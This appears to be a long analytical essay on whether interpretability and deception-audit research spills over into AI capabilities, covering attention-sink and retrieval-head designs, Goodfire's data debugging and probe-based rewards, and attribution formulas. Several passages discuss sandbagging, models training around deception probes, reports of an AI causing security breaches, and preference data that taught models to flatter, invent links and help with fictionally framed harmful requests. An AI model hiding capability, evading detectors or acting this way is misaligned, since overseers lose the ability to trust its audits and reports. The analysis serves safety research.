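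The StreamingLLM method keeps the first four tokens and a moving window of recent ones. It works on existing models without further training and remained stable on texts of 4 million tokens. It was up to 22.2 times as fast as the only workable alternative in the comparison, which recomputes the whole window for each new token. StreamingLLM lets a conversation continue beyond the window's length, but the model can't use anything that has left the window.

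Looking inside the model clearly helped to explain this failure, but the engineers may not have needed the explanation to fix it. They could see from perplexity alone that the model broke down as soon as the first tokens left the cache, and trying to keep one, two, four or eight of them would have shown that four were enough. They classify their work as a method for handling long texts, not as interpretability.

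### Gated attention, where the explanation came second

A later design removes most of the attention sink, which makes it look like another product of the same discovery. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, working mainly in Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate after each attention head. If *Y* is the head's output and *X* is the layer's input for the current token, the gated output is:

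*Y*′ = *Y* × sigmoid(*XW*)

The model learns the table *W*, and each entry is multiplied by its own gate, so a gate of 0.1 reduces an entry to a tenth of its size. A head with nothing useful to add can now produce almost no output, so it no longer has to put its surplus weight on the first token.

In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. The gate increased running time by less than 2%. It also made training more stable, which let the team use higher learning rates.

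The team compared more than 30 variants, with gates of different kinds in different positions, and chose the one that performed best. They had not set out to design a gate that would remove the sink, and they measured attention afterwards to help explain why the chosen variant worked.

Qiu and colleagues' results suggest that removing the attention sink was not the main reason perplexity improved. In one variant, they placed the gate earlier, on the values that a head mixes together. The first token still received 29.7% of the attention, yet perplexity fell to 5.820, almost four-fifths of the full improvement. In another, the gate couldn't go below 0.5. The sink stayed nearly as large as before, at 45.1%, but the model still achieved nearly half of the improvement. They attribute the gains partly to the flexibility the gate adds between two steps that would otherwise amount to a single, fairly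 limited one.

Attention sinks may matter more for very long texts. Before the team extended smaller models to handle 128,000 tokens, the gated and ordinary versions scored almost the same on a long-text benchmark at 32,000 tokens. After the extension, the gated version scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary version scored 31.7. Qiu and colleagues suspect that sinks adapt poorly to the extension method, but they don't have a rigorous explanation.

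Other researchers had also arrived at similar designs in different ways. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2023 project by Bondarenko and others that added gates to attention to prevent extreme activations, which make a model's numbers hard to store at low precision. Gates go back at least to the LSTM, a network design from 1997. Gated attention is therefore weak evidence that studying internals leads to better architectures, even though the design has a striking effect on what researchers see inside the model.

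### Retrieval heads and smaller caches

StreamingLLM discards the middle of a long text for every head, but some heads need it. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, a 2024 paper, identifies these heads with a "needle in a haystack" test. The researchers hide a short passage in a long, unrelated text and ask a question about it. As the model copies the answer, they check which heads give their highest attention weight to the token being copied. A head that does this for eight tokens of a ten-token passage scores 0.8 on that test.

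The paper presents retrieval heads as an advance in mechanistic interpretability. Some methods of compressing the cache, including StreamingLLM's, make a model lose facts because they deprive retrieval heads of the tokens they need. The paper recommends that future work on compression take these heads into account.

*DuoAttention* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) followed this recommendation six months later. Its lead author and one co-author had also worked on StreamingLLM. DuoAttention keeps the full cache for retrieval heads and only the first and most recent tokens for the other heads.

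Keeping a full cache for only some attention heads can save a lot of memory. According to Xiao and colleagues, the cache for a million tokens takes at least 137 gigabytes in Llama 3 8B, more than a standard 80-gigabyte chip can hold. If half the heads keep a full cache, the total falls to about 69 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the other heads. With that proportion, the model still found hidden passages about as well as before. An older Llama model, in which heads don't share keys and values, needed a full cache for only a quarter of its heads.

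In tests, DuoAttention cut memory use by a factor of up to 2.55 and generated text up to 2.18 times as fast, with little loss of accuracy. In newer models whose heads share keys and values, the largest factors were 1.67 for memory and 1.50 for speed. Combining DuoAttention with storing the model's numbers at lower precision made it possible to fit 3.3 million tokens on one chip.

The team took the idea of retrieval heads from the earlier paper but used a different method to find them. They measured how much the model's output changed when a head lost access to the middle of the text because, they point out, the head's attention weights don't reveal this.

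1. They gave each group of heads that shares a cache a number α between 0 and 1, starting at 1. The heads' output became α times the result with the full text plus (1 − α) times the result with only the first and latest tokens.
2. They hid ten random passwords of 32 words each in long texts and had the model repeat them.
3. They adjusted the α values, leaving the model itself unchanged, to keep its final activations close to the originals while penalising high values of α.
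4. They kept a full cache for the heads with the highest α and a short one for the rest.

This takes a few hours on a machine with eight chips, because there are only a few thousand numbers to adjust. The team adapted the procedure from methods for removing unneeded parts of image-recognition networks, and it worked better than selecting heads by their attention weights. DuoAttention is still the clearest case of an interpretability finding leading to a more efficient system, because the link is explicit, the system followed soon after the finding, and the design depends on a difference between heads that the earlier work described. But the final selection of heads came from an ordinary engineering method.

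Researchers also still use the original score. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) starts from the same copying test and aims to improve long-text performance by optimising retrieval heads, so the finding has led to attempts to make models more capable as well as more efficient.

### The cases sorted by tool

The table arranges the five designs by the method that revealed the relevant behaviour.

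| Method | Finding | Design | Reported gain | What the designers credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns, ablation and analysis of small models' weights | Induction heads | H3 | A hybrid generates text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer | Recall tests based on induction heads, and linear attention |
| The same, through recall tests | Induction heads | Hyena | 20% less training compute for equal perplexity | Mechanistic interpretability, by name |
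| Plots of attention and removal of tokens | Attention sinks | StreamingLLM | Up to 22.2 times as fast as recomputing the window | The team's own analysis of attention |
| Comparison of variants, with attention measured afterwards | Attention sinks | Gated attention | Perplexity of 5.76 instead of 6.03, and better results on very long texts | Mainly experiments with gates |
| Attention during copying, then trained α values | Retrieval heads | DuoAttention | Memory use lower by a factor of up to 2.55 | Earlier work for the idea of retrieval heads, but not for the method of finding them |

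The gains in these designs came from inspecting attention, removing parts of a model or its input, and comparing designs. None of the designs relied on an SAE, transcoder, attribution graph, feature label or NLA. Machine-learning engineers routinely remove components to see which ones matter, and they don't need deception research to do so, although this kind of ablation resembles the experiments that researchers use to check an attribution graph.

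This pattern is partly due to timing. H3 and Hyena appeared before SAEs became a common tool for language models in late 2023, and StreamingLLM appeared at about the same time. Ameisen and colleagues didn't publish their method for attribution graphs until 2025. These designs are therefore good evidence of where several well-known gains came from, but much weaker evidence of what newer tools can do. Five designs are also too few to show that nobody has used an SAE or an attribution graph to make a model more efficient.

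The newer tools are less likely to contribute in this area, for technical reasons. Attribution graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they don't explain attention, the part of the model that all five designs changed. A transcoder is also a poor replacement for the layers it imitates, because it usually has far more features than those layers have neurons and is still less accurate.

The finding by Tigges and colleagues that a few hundred neurons per layer account for most of each layer's effect looks more promising for efficiency. However, they selected the most active neurons after the model had computed them all. To avoid most of that computation, an engineer would need a way to predict which neurons will matter using little compute.

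In their 2025 review of the field, Sharkey and colleagues suggest that mechanistic interpretability could make models more efficient by helping developers skip computations that don't affect the output, transfer knowledge to smaller models more effectively, or build components whose workings they understand. They describe most of these as possibilities rather than results, and cite H3 as an example of work on such components. Audit tools have a better record in training and data repair, where a developer needs to find out what went wrong with a particular model rather than invent a new design.

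### What the published record leaves out

Studying model internals probably leads to better designs less often than the published cases suggest. A team that builds a layer based on something it saw in a model has little reason to publish if the layer doesn't work, so nobody knows how many such failures there have been alongside successes like H3 and DuoAttention.

The evidence is also narrow, since four of the five designs come from two research circles. H3 and Hyena came from overlapping groups centred on Stanford, and StreamingLLM and DuoAttention share a lead author at MIT. Their papers report results only for models with published weights or models the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show whether the gains would hold at the scale of a leading company's closed system.

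Explicit credit to interpretability is also an imperfect guide to its contribution. Researchers may mention it because it explains well a design they reached by trial and error, or leave it out because they regard looking at attention weights as ordinary engineering. The Hyena paper names mechanistic interpretability and the StreamingLLM paper does not, although the StreamingLLM team put more effort into examining a trained model's internals. Counting only explicit acknowledgements would therefore rank the two papers in the wrong order.

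Secrecy biases the record in the other direction. A company that cuts the cost of its chatbot by studying the model's internals has a commercial reason to keep the method secret, and some researchers may also withhold results for safety reasons. A forum comment posted under the name of Christopher Olah, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the paper on induction heads, describes what is apparently the company's policy. Under that policy, no area of research is automatically considered safe to publish, and the company weighs the safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities. If such a policy works as intended, the findings most useful for building better models are the least likely to be published.

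The possibility of unpublished work matters most for SAEs, transcoders and attribution graphs, because few people outside the developers can make them for a frontier model. Academics could find attention sinks in a downloaded Llama model, and they published the result, but a developer that used an attribution graph to redesign its own model could easily publish nothing about it. The best-known efficiency gains did not come from these audit tools, but that is better evidence about the years up to 2023, when much of the relevant work was public, than about what developers have done with the tools since.

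## Uses of the same tools in training and debugging models

The tools that auditors rely on have done little to improve model architecture, but they are well suited to diagnosing why a finished or partly trained model misbehaves. A developer can use the diagnosis to repair the training data. Developers can also use a detector's scores as a training reward, or pay a company to do either. All of these improve models in some sense, and whether they count as capability spillover depends on the kind of improvement.

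### Capability, reliability and alignment

A model's capability is the hardest work it can do. Its reliability is how consistently it does the work it is capable of, and its alignment is whether it tries to do what its developers and users intend. A model that writes good English and Russian but sometimes answers an English speaker in Russian is unreliable. Misreporting a test result to please a grader is a failure of alignment, even in a model that programs well.

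These categories are hard to separate in long tasks. Suppose a job takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It finishes the job without an error in about 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). If a repair raises the success rate per step to 99%, it finishes about 90% of the time. The model can't do any step that it couldn't do before, but a customer can now give it a job it used to fail most of the time, and a benchmark made of whole jobs would show a large gain in capability.

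Honesty also has commercial value. A law firm would pay more for a model that admits it doesn't know a precedent than for a model that makes one up.

### From Russian replies to faulty training pairs

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic's researchers investigated early versions that sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. They ran an NLA, which turns activations into text, on these conversations. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the text indicated that Opus persistently represented the user as a native speaker of a particular language other than English.

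In the Russian conversation, references to Russian appeared in the NLA text before the user's mention of vodka, which had looked like the obvious cue. Opus also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then counted the languages named in the NLA text for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The language Opus would eventually use came up persistently, long before Opus wrote any of it, while other foreign languages hardly came up, a pattern that random confabulation by the NLA would not produce.

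This suggested that someone may have translated foreign-language prompts in the training data into English but left the replies in the original language. Such pairs would teach a model to guess the user's "real" language from faint hints. The team later found training data that matched this description. This is good evidence for the explanation, though the strongest test would be to retrain without those pairs and see whether the switching stops.

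The NLA may not have been essential. An engineer who had seen the odd replies could have used ordinary language-identification software to look for pairs whose prompt and reply were in different languages. The NLA made that search obvious to try.

Removing such pairs makes a model more reliable. It would not give Opus a new ability, because Opus could already write in all these languages. The fault had nothing to do with deception, but the researchers diagnosed it in the same audit in which they looked for unspoken suspicion of tests, and they used the same kind of tool for both.

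### Predicting what preference data will teach

Anthropic's team started from a visible fault and worked back to the data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) instead try to predict faults before training starts. They study preference data, which consists of prompts with two replies each, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Training on this data makes a model more likely to write replies like the chosen ones. Their main dataset is Dolci, which has about 260,000 pairs. The research institute Ai2 published it and used it to train its Olmo 3 models.

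The method uses an SAE to list the differences between chosen and rejected replies.

1. The researchers run the SAE on both replies in every pair and record which features are active.
2. They group features that tend to be active together, and a language model describes each group after reading examples.
3. They group pairs whose replies cover similar subjects, ignoring which reply was the chosen one.
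4. For each group of pairs and each group of features, they compute Δ = (average of *u* inside the group of pairs) − (average of *u* in the rest of the data). Here *u* measures how much more often the features are active in the chosen reply than in the rejected one.

In a hypothetical group of pairs, the user wraps a harmful request in a story. Features for refusing are active in 10% of the chosen replies and 60% of the rejected ones, so *u* averages −0.5. In the rest of the data it averages 0.05. Δ is then −0.55, a sign that training will teach the model to refuse less in response to this kind of story. Subtracting the average for the rest of the data matters because chosen replies may be longer throughout the dataset, which would make many features more active in them.

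To check their predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared its replies before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the actual changes across groups of features (an R² of 0.9). A second version of the method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached an R² of 0.58. Many of those kinds each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs, which may be too few to change a model noticeably. The researchers used SAE features both to predict the changes and to measure them, so a change that the SAE has no feature for would not lower either figure.

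The predictions exposed several behaviours that nobody had meant to teach. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes pairs in which the chosen reply plays along with a fictional frame for a harmful request and the rejected reply refuses. The model declined to describe an illegal gun modification for a supposed thriller before preference training, but tried to help afterwards. The trained model also gave many more web links in reply to sensitive questions, almost all of them invented, and flattered people who sent it meaningless theories of physics. One group of pairs rewarded detailed stories about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond, which no one would have written a test for.

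Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model learning an unwanted trait from data like this. They could remove the examples or words that carry it. They could add an instruction that asks for the trait during training and drop the instruction afterwards, so that the model associates the trait with the instruction. They could steer the model's activations towards the trait during training, which leaves the training with less reason to build the trait in. Or they could subtract a detector's score *s* from the reward *r*:

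*r*′ = *r* − λ*s*

A reply full of emojis might have a reward of 5 and an emoji score of 3, while a plain reply has a reward of 4 and an emoji score of 0. Subtracting λ = 0.5 times the emoji score changes the rewards to 3.5 and 4, so the plain reply now has the higher reward.

As a controlled test, the team planted references to goblins in 5% of the training data. The model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions, and the interventions reduced this substantially. The interventions worked less well on faults that occur naturally in a narrow context. Goodfire acknowledges that they only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

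Ai2 published its own account of the work, with results for Olmo, in September 2026. Preference training had improved Olmo's general capabilities but made it more willing to comply with harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this change to individual Dolci pairs and tested fixes designed to keep the improvements. Goodfire's earlier *Probe-Based Data Attribution* had used probes to do something similar for OLMo 2 7B, and retraining without the flagged data significantly reduced the harmful compliance. A developer who already knows which behaviour to look for may therefore not need an SAE. A tool that lists whatever is present has a clear advantage for finding faults that nobody has thought of, such as the fish stories, and this is one of the better uses found so far for SAEs and automatic feature labels.

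Restoring safeguards improves alignment directly and affects capability indirectly. Goodfire reports that training on the repaired data gives roughly the same performance boost as training on the original, without the damage to safety. The boost comes from the preference data, not from the SAE. A developer who would have used the original data anyway therefore gets a safer model of equal ability, while one who would have rejected it as too harmful gets a more capable model. Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it is building the method into a product, and Ai2 was publicising its own open models.

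The method can also strengthen a trait a developer likes. Bhalla and colleagues used it to make models more playful and to adjust how formal they sound, changes that have more to do with a product's appeal than with safety.

### Rewarding a model for what its activations reveal

Goodfire put a detector for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, inside the training loop. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and scoring a claim about a historical figure requires looking the fact up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check a sample of Gemma 3 12B's answers. They then trained probes to reproduce Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

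One probe locates each factual claim in an answer, and another estimates whether the claim is false. When the second probe flags a claim, Gemma must either stand by it, withdraw it or correct it. Two further probes score the withdrawals and corrections. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and staying on topic, so an illegible correction earns little even if the probe scores it highly. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 training steps. They estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, some 90 times as much.

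The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma on questions the team had held back for testing.

- The trained model made 10 fewer false claims of its own accord.
- Corrections inserted into an answer prevented about 35 more, because later sentences no longer built on the mistake and the model became more careful.
- The corrections and withdrawals themselves dealt with about 13.

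The most informative baseline is the original Gemma with the same probes and inserted corrections but no new training. It achieved a reduction of about 31%, more than half of the total. Even in the full system, the probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

Goodfire wrote in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it had halved hallucinations with "interpretability-informed training". This overstates the effect of the training, because the trained model hallucinated only 10% less on its own. The rest of the reduction depended on running the probes while the model answered.

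Some checks support the method. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply learned to say less. Its scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by one percentage point or less. Its score on the other, the general-knowledge test MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, although Goodfire's shorter account, *Features as Rewards*, reports no degradation. One weakness is that Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers. If Gemini tends to misjudge some kinds of claim, the probes could have learned its errors, and the final test would have rewarded those errors.

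Gemma became more reliable, though the benchmark scores suggest that it did not become more capable. By withdrawing claims it had reason to doubt, it also became more honest in the sense that Hendrycks and Woodside recommend. Corrections are harder to classify because replacing a false claim with a true one makes a model more accurate as well as more candid.

There is also some evidence here for their warning that lie detection could uncover hidden knowledge. Prasad and colleagues had the untrained Gemma write 256 possible responses to each flagged claim, then picked the best using either the probes' scores or Gemma's own ratings. Picking by the probes' scores succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations contained information about which responses were good that it could not express when asked. The probes let the system use knowledge already in the model, and a user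 would notice the difference.

### What training does to a detector

Using a detector as a training reward can make it unreliable. A model can earn a better score by behaving better or by changing in some way that makes the detector less accurate, and the reward alone doesn't distinguish the two. The notes to Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a podcast interview with Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, make the general point that training will inevitably find ways around attempts to stop a model from learning what the training objective favours. They recommend changing the objective instead, so that it no longer favours a workaround.

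Goodfire tried to reduce the risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training could affect its reward only through the words it wrote, not by altering the activations that the probes read. After training, the probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. This is encouraging, but Prasad and colleagues made the comparison on a single training run and studied factual mistakes in long answers. The result is little evidence of how the probes would perform on a much larger model under longer training, or on a deceptive model.

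The stakes are higher for deception. If a company trained a model with its only deception probe and the probe then stopped flagging deception, the company could not tell whether the model had become honest or the probe had stopped working. It would need at least one other detector that had not been used in training. Using a probe this way may improve the product but make the audit less reliable, a safety drawback that the usual debate about spillover omits.

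### Silico and the market for interpretability

Companies that lack interpretability researchers can now buy the tools. Goodfire sells Silico, a platform for inspecting and modifying models. According to the research firm Verdantix, its users include teams in life sciences, robotics and language models. Individual researchers can download it, and companies can run a version on their own systems, with consulting as an extra. In MIT Technology Review's *This startup's new mechanistic interpretability tool lets you debug LLMs*, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, says AI agents can now do much of the interpretability work that his staff used to do. If he is right, the shortage of trained people will limit the spread of these methods less.

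Some of the uses that Goodfire advertises would help an auditor, such as finding out whether a prediction rests on real understanding or on an accident of the data. Others are for building stronger models. In *Build AI models the way you write software*, Goodfire offers to detect undertraining and information bottlenecks, and to help a model generalise further from the same data or less by changing its data, objective or architecture. It also promises that the internals that make a model interpretable make it "more capable". The page is advertising and includes no experiments to support these claims.

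Goodfire's front page, *Understand and debug your AI model*, reports that feeding information from a generative model's internals back into the model produced about 30% more viable candidates with the desired properties in materials design. That would be a gain in capability with no obvious connection to honesty or control, though the figure again comes from the seller.

Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion when it raised $150 million, and in the announcement Goodfire presented itself as both an alignment company and a partner for businesses that want to improve their models. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than four times that valuation. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times during a summer when OpenAI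 staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. OpenAI has also made Goodfire one of its embedded assessors.

Safety concerns therefore seem to have at least prompted the talks. But a buyer would get methods for training models as well as for diagnosing them, because the two sets of methods are mostly the same. The talks are also some evidence that a safety failure can raise the commercial value of interpretability, and so increase the funding for tools that serve both purposes.

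### Safety work succeeding, or spillover

People who see these cases as a success for safety can argue that an audit is of little use if nobody fixes the problems it finds. In his essay on intentional design, McGrath describes the aim as guiding new minds "to share our values". On that view, a model that loses its safeguards or invents its sources is an early, mild case of the problem alignment research exists to solve. If a method also improves the product, developers will adopt it without pressure from regulators.

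A critic can reply that this advantage is a problem, because developers already have strong commercial reasons to stop their models inventing links or answering in the wrong language. Safety researchers who help them are therefore doing work that customers would have paid for. More reliable models also sell better, and the revenue pays for training the next one. A team that can predict the effects of its data wastes fewer training runs, which leaves more computing power for other experiments.

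Much of this disagreement depends on what the developer would have done without the repair. Suppose a model invents legal citations. If its developer would have sold it to law firms anyway, fixing the fault protects the firms' clients and is mostly a gain for safety. If the fault had kept law firms from buying it, the fix mainly expands the market. Often both are partly true, because some firms would have bought the faulty model and others would have waited.

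The results published so far fit the safety reading better than Silico's advertising does. The language-switching and hallucination cases show models using abilities they already had, and the Dolci work recovered safeguards that ordinary training had damaged. None of them shows a language model solving problems it couldn't solve before. The distinction between using existing abilities and gaining new ones is meaningful for models that answer one question at a time, but much less so for agents that work through hundreds of steps, because a small gain in reliability can decide whether an agent finishes at all.

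Developers could measure part of the difference by giving a model many attempts at each problem before and after a repair. If its success rate on a single attempt rises from 60% to 75%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in twenty attempts stays at 90%, the repair has made the model more reliable without extending what it can do. This test would fail if the model were deliberately underperforming, a case that matters for deception research. Such a model might fail all twenty attempts, and both rates would jump once its developer found and removed the sandbagging. The results would show a large gain in capability, although the developer had only stopped the model from hiding what it could already do.

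## How much of the spillover should be charged to deception work

A deception project can depend completely on a shared tool and still contribute almost nothing to the capability gains from that tool. If an auditor downloads an existing SAE, engineers elsewhere can use the same SAE to repair their training data whether or not the audit takes place. But if a company builds an SAE for an audit, and its engineers then use it to improve the next model, the audit is partly responsible for the improvement.

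### Share of use and share of responsibility

A simple formula separates the two cases:

capability spillover = *d* + *m* × *V*

Here *d* is what the project's own findings contribute to capabilities, *V* is the value of the shared tools to people who build models, and *m* is the fraction of *V* that exists only because of the project. If nobody else would have made the same findings, the project's marginal spillover is *d* + *mV*.

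Critics who point out how heavily deception research uses interpretability tools are describing a project's share of use, *s*. If deception audits make up 10% of the use of an SAE, average attribution assigns them 10% of its effect on capabilities. That method is reasonable for dividing an electricity bill, which has to be paid in full, but it is a poor guide to whether a project should go ahead, because cancelling the project would rarely remove 10% of the effect.

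Values of *m* don't have to add up to 100% the way shares of use do. Suppose three safety teams each ask a developer for an NLA, and the developer will build one if at least one team asks. For each team, *m* is zero, because the other two requests would have been enough. For the three teams together, *m* is 100%. A funder considering a single grant therefore needs that project's *m*, while anyone making a claim about deception research in general needs the *m* of the whole field, which can be much larger than any single project's.

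### Three projects with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the shared tools save developers $100 million in computing costs in each of three cases.

- The first project trains a probe on activations that another team has stored. It makes up 2% of the use of the recording software and adds nothing to that software. Its design for a cheap monitor saves developers $0.1 million.
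- The second project audits an open model with a released SAE. It makes up 10% of the SAE's use, and its bug reports add 0.2% to the SAE's value. Its findings about training save developers $0.5 million.
- The third project audits a frontier model and pays for a new dictionary or NLA to do so. It also makes up 10% of the tool's use, and its findings are also worth $0.5 million. But there is a 30% chance that nobody would have built the tool without it.

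| Project | *d* ($m) | *s* | *m* | Charge by share of use, *d* + *sV* ($m) | Marginal spillover, *d* + *mV* ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on stored activations | 0.1 | 2% | 0% | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Audit with a released SAE | 0.5 | 10% | 0.2% | 10.5 | 0.7 |
| Audit that pays for a new tool | 0.5 | 10% | 30% | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Average attribution charges both audits the same amount, which is 15 times the first audit's spillover but only about a third of the second's. The second audit's spillover also depends almost entirely on *m*, the chance that nobody else would have built the tool. If *m* were 5% instead of 30%, that spillover would fall from $30.5 million to $5.5 million.

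### When a project only brings a tool forward

Often a tool would have appeared anyway, but later. Suppose developers gain *v* a year from a tool until something better replaces it, *L* years after its release. If they would have had the tool *t* years later without the project, the project's spillover is:

*d* + *v* × *t*

This is the earlier formula with *m* = *t*/*L*. If the $100 million is spread evenly over four years, *v* is $25 million a year. The spillover is then $13 million for an audit that brings the tool forward by six months, and about $2.6 million for one that brings it forward by a month. Chalnev's independent work on a similar pair of models suggests that *t* was short for the NLA as a method.

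A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* quotes the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, who describes the whole field's effect in time. In his example, good public interpretability tools bring capabilities forward by six months over five years, but everyone can and does look inside their models. He would choose that world over one without the tools. The six months are a guess about *V*, and a project with an *m* of 1% would account for about two days of them.

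A total in dollars leaves out an effect of timing. A gain in capabilities that arrives six months early can do more harm than the same gain later if safety measures are not ready. But the audit's safety findings also arrive earlier, and the developer might need them to get those measures ready.

### Whether someone else would build the tools

Some buyers and users of interpretability tools don't care about deception. *V* includes their gains, but their demand also lowers *m*, because they might pay for the tools themselves. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay from Stanford University, credits the study of attention with fundamental improvements to models and calls on researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Sharkey and colleagues add a scientific motive. A network that predicts protein structures better than any human-designed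 tool may represent something about proteins that biologists don't yet know, and biologists would need interpretability to find out what it is.

Lawrence Chan, who wrote the publishing post with Marius Hobbhahn (now chief executive of Apollo Research), made a similar point in a comment on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a forum post about H3. He noted that people outside AI safety had also done interpretability research that capabilities papers credited.

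This argument is stronger for methods than for finished tools. Several groups can think of the same training objective, but only a developer can train an NLA on its own closed model, and it may have no reason to do so until it needs one for an audit. The benefit would then go mostly to that developer.

*V* and *m* also tend to move in opposite directions. The more obviously valuable a tool is for building models, the more likely developers are to pay for it without help from safety researchers. A tool with a *V* of $100 million and an *m* of 5% has the same spillover through shared tools as one with a *V* of $10 million and an *m* of 50%. Spillover is largest when a tool turns out to be very valuable and nobody outside safety research expected it to be. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise thought that a few findings account for most of the impact of research, and they warned that five harmless minor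 publications are no evidence that a major one will be harmless.

### Whether safety teams pay for the tools

The best evidence that deception work raises *m* comes from the developers. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in investigations of misbehaviour, which often depend on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted or which details of the situation led it to act. Because these investigations now shape the team's agenda, some of its new tools probably wouldn't exist, or would have come later, without them. OpenAI's talks with Goodfire after its security breaches are further evidence.

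Commenters on the publishing post disagreed about why a company like Anthropic pays for interpretability research. One suspected that the team was under pressure to produce insights that would help the rest of the company with capabilities. Another thought the team more likely chose its own research directions. A third was sure that possible capability gains were part of why Anthropic funded the work, but expected the company to also welcome a result that made networks much better understood without making them smarter.

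None of them offered evidence from inside the company. But if the suspicious commenter was right, less of the spillover should be charged to deception research, because the company would have paid for the tools anyway to improve its models. Evidence that a developer values interpretability for capabilities therefore raises the estimate of *V* and lowers the estimate of *m*. Critics who cite such evidence usually mention only the increase in *V*.

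### The debate over publication

A tool kept inside one company can help only that company. Publishing it raises *V* by adding users, and a project that publishes a method nobody else would have released is responsible for those users' gains. Hobbhahn and Chan describe three ways in which published interpretability research could advance capabilities.

1. Research might directly produce a more capable network, for example through an attempt to make a network easier to interpret. They knew of no case where this had happened.
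2. A finding might inspire capabilities research. The authors of two papers on capabilities had confirmed to them that the work on induction heads was a core motivation.
3. A tool might speed up ordinary development. An engineer who can tell whether a network has learned a concept needs fewer rounds of fine-tuning to teach it.

The third route matters most for current audit tools, and the uses of NLAs and SAEs to repair training data are early examples of it. Hobbhahn and Chan wrote in 2023 that interpretability had caused very few capability gains, but they warned that this might be because the field was not yet advanced enough to be useful. Developers' recent use of the tools partly supports that warning, though the published gains are mostly in reliability.

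They advised choosing where to publish according to risk. Results can go to a few trusted people, to the forums where safety researchers post, to a preprint server or to a conference. Each audience is larger than the last, and a smaller proportion of it cares about safety. They suggested starting with the smallest audience for work with high potential for capabilities, because nobody can take back an idea once it is public. They rated detection methods such as probing as less risky, since these seldom have major implications for how to build a network. That favours deception research, or at least the part that resembles the first project in the example.

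Some safety researchers wanted much more secrecy. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that, if it were up to him, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promised not to use them to advance capabilities. James Payor, in the replies, admired Anthropic's early work on transformer circuits but thought publishing it had probably been harmful, partly because it inspired designs like Hyena. He reasoned that improving models seems easier than understanding them, and that many more people are trying to improve them.

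Others thought the worry was exaggerated. A contributor who signed as Richard favoured publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability research and considered its risks far down the list of things to worry about. Nanda opposed secrecy because he thought the field needed to grow and improve a lot. He thought choosing what to research mattered more than choosing what to publish, since a project that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing. Casper agreed that it is often better to avoid such work. He added that most existing methods that make a network more interpretable also make it less capable, which he saw as an extra reason to publish them.

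H3, the strongest example for secrecy, now looks weaker than it once did. In his comment on the case study, Chan wrote that concern about H3 had helped prompt the publishing post, but that H3 shouldn't change anyone's views much in either direction. As far as he knew, no capability advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. He did not conclude that everything was safe to publish. When so few advances last, each case provides little evidence, and a single one that did last could have a very large effect.

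The size of the stakes is also guesswork, since nobody in the exchange had measured anything. One commenter estimated that publishing norms could change the speed of capabilities progress by around 10%, which over five years would match 1a3orn's six months. Another doubted that any one person's work had mattered that much, and offered to bet that good engineers would not put any of Olah's interpretability papers among the ten best things to read.

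Hobbhahn and Chan's post also gives a reason to keep a deception test secret even if the project behind it has no capability spillover. Developers might train their models against a published test and so make it unreliable.

### When better models produce better tools

Interpretability tools and capabilities are linked partly because progress in capabilities improves the tools. A more capable model may provide a better reader for its own NLA, and the design changes that made Cammarata's image networks easier to interpret were originally meant to help such networks learn. Where the tools improve this way without extra safety work, a safety project is responsible for less of their value. Someone who saw tools and models improve together might otherwise credit the tools for both improvements.

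The two effects can also reinforce each other. If every dollar of capability gain from a tool leads to better tools that produce another 20 cents of gain, the total is 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or $1.25. In the invented example, this would raise the third project's spillover through tools from $30 million to $37.5 million. Payor described a less favourable cycle, in which interpretability gives people a little more understanding of their networks, and then someone uses that understanding to build a more complicated network that they understand less.

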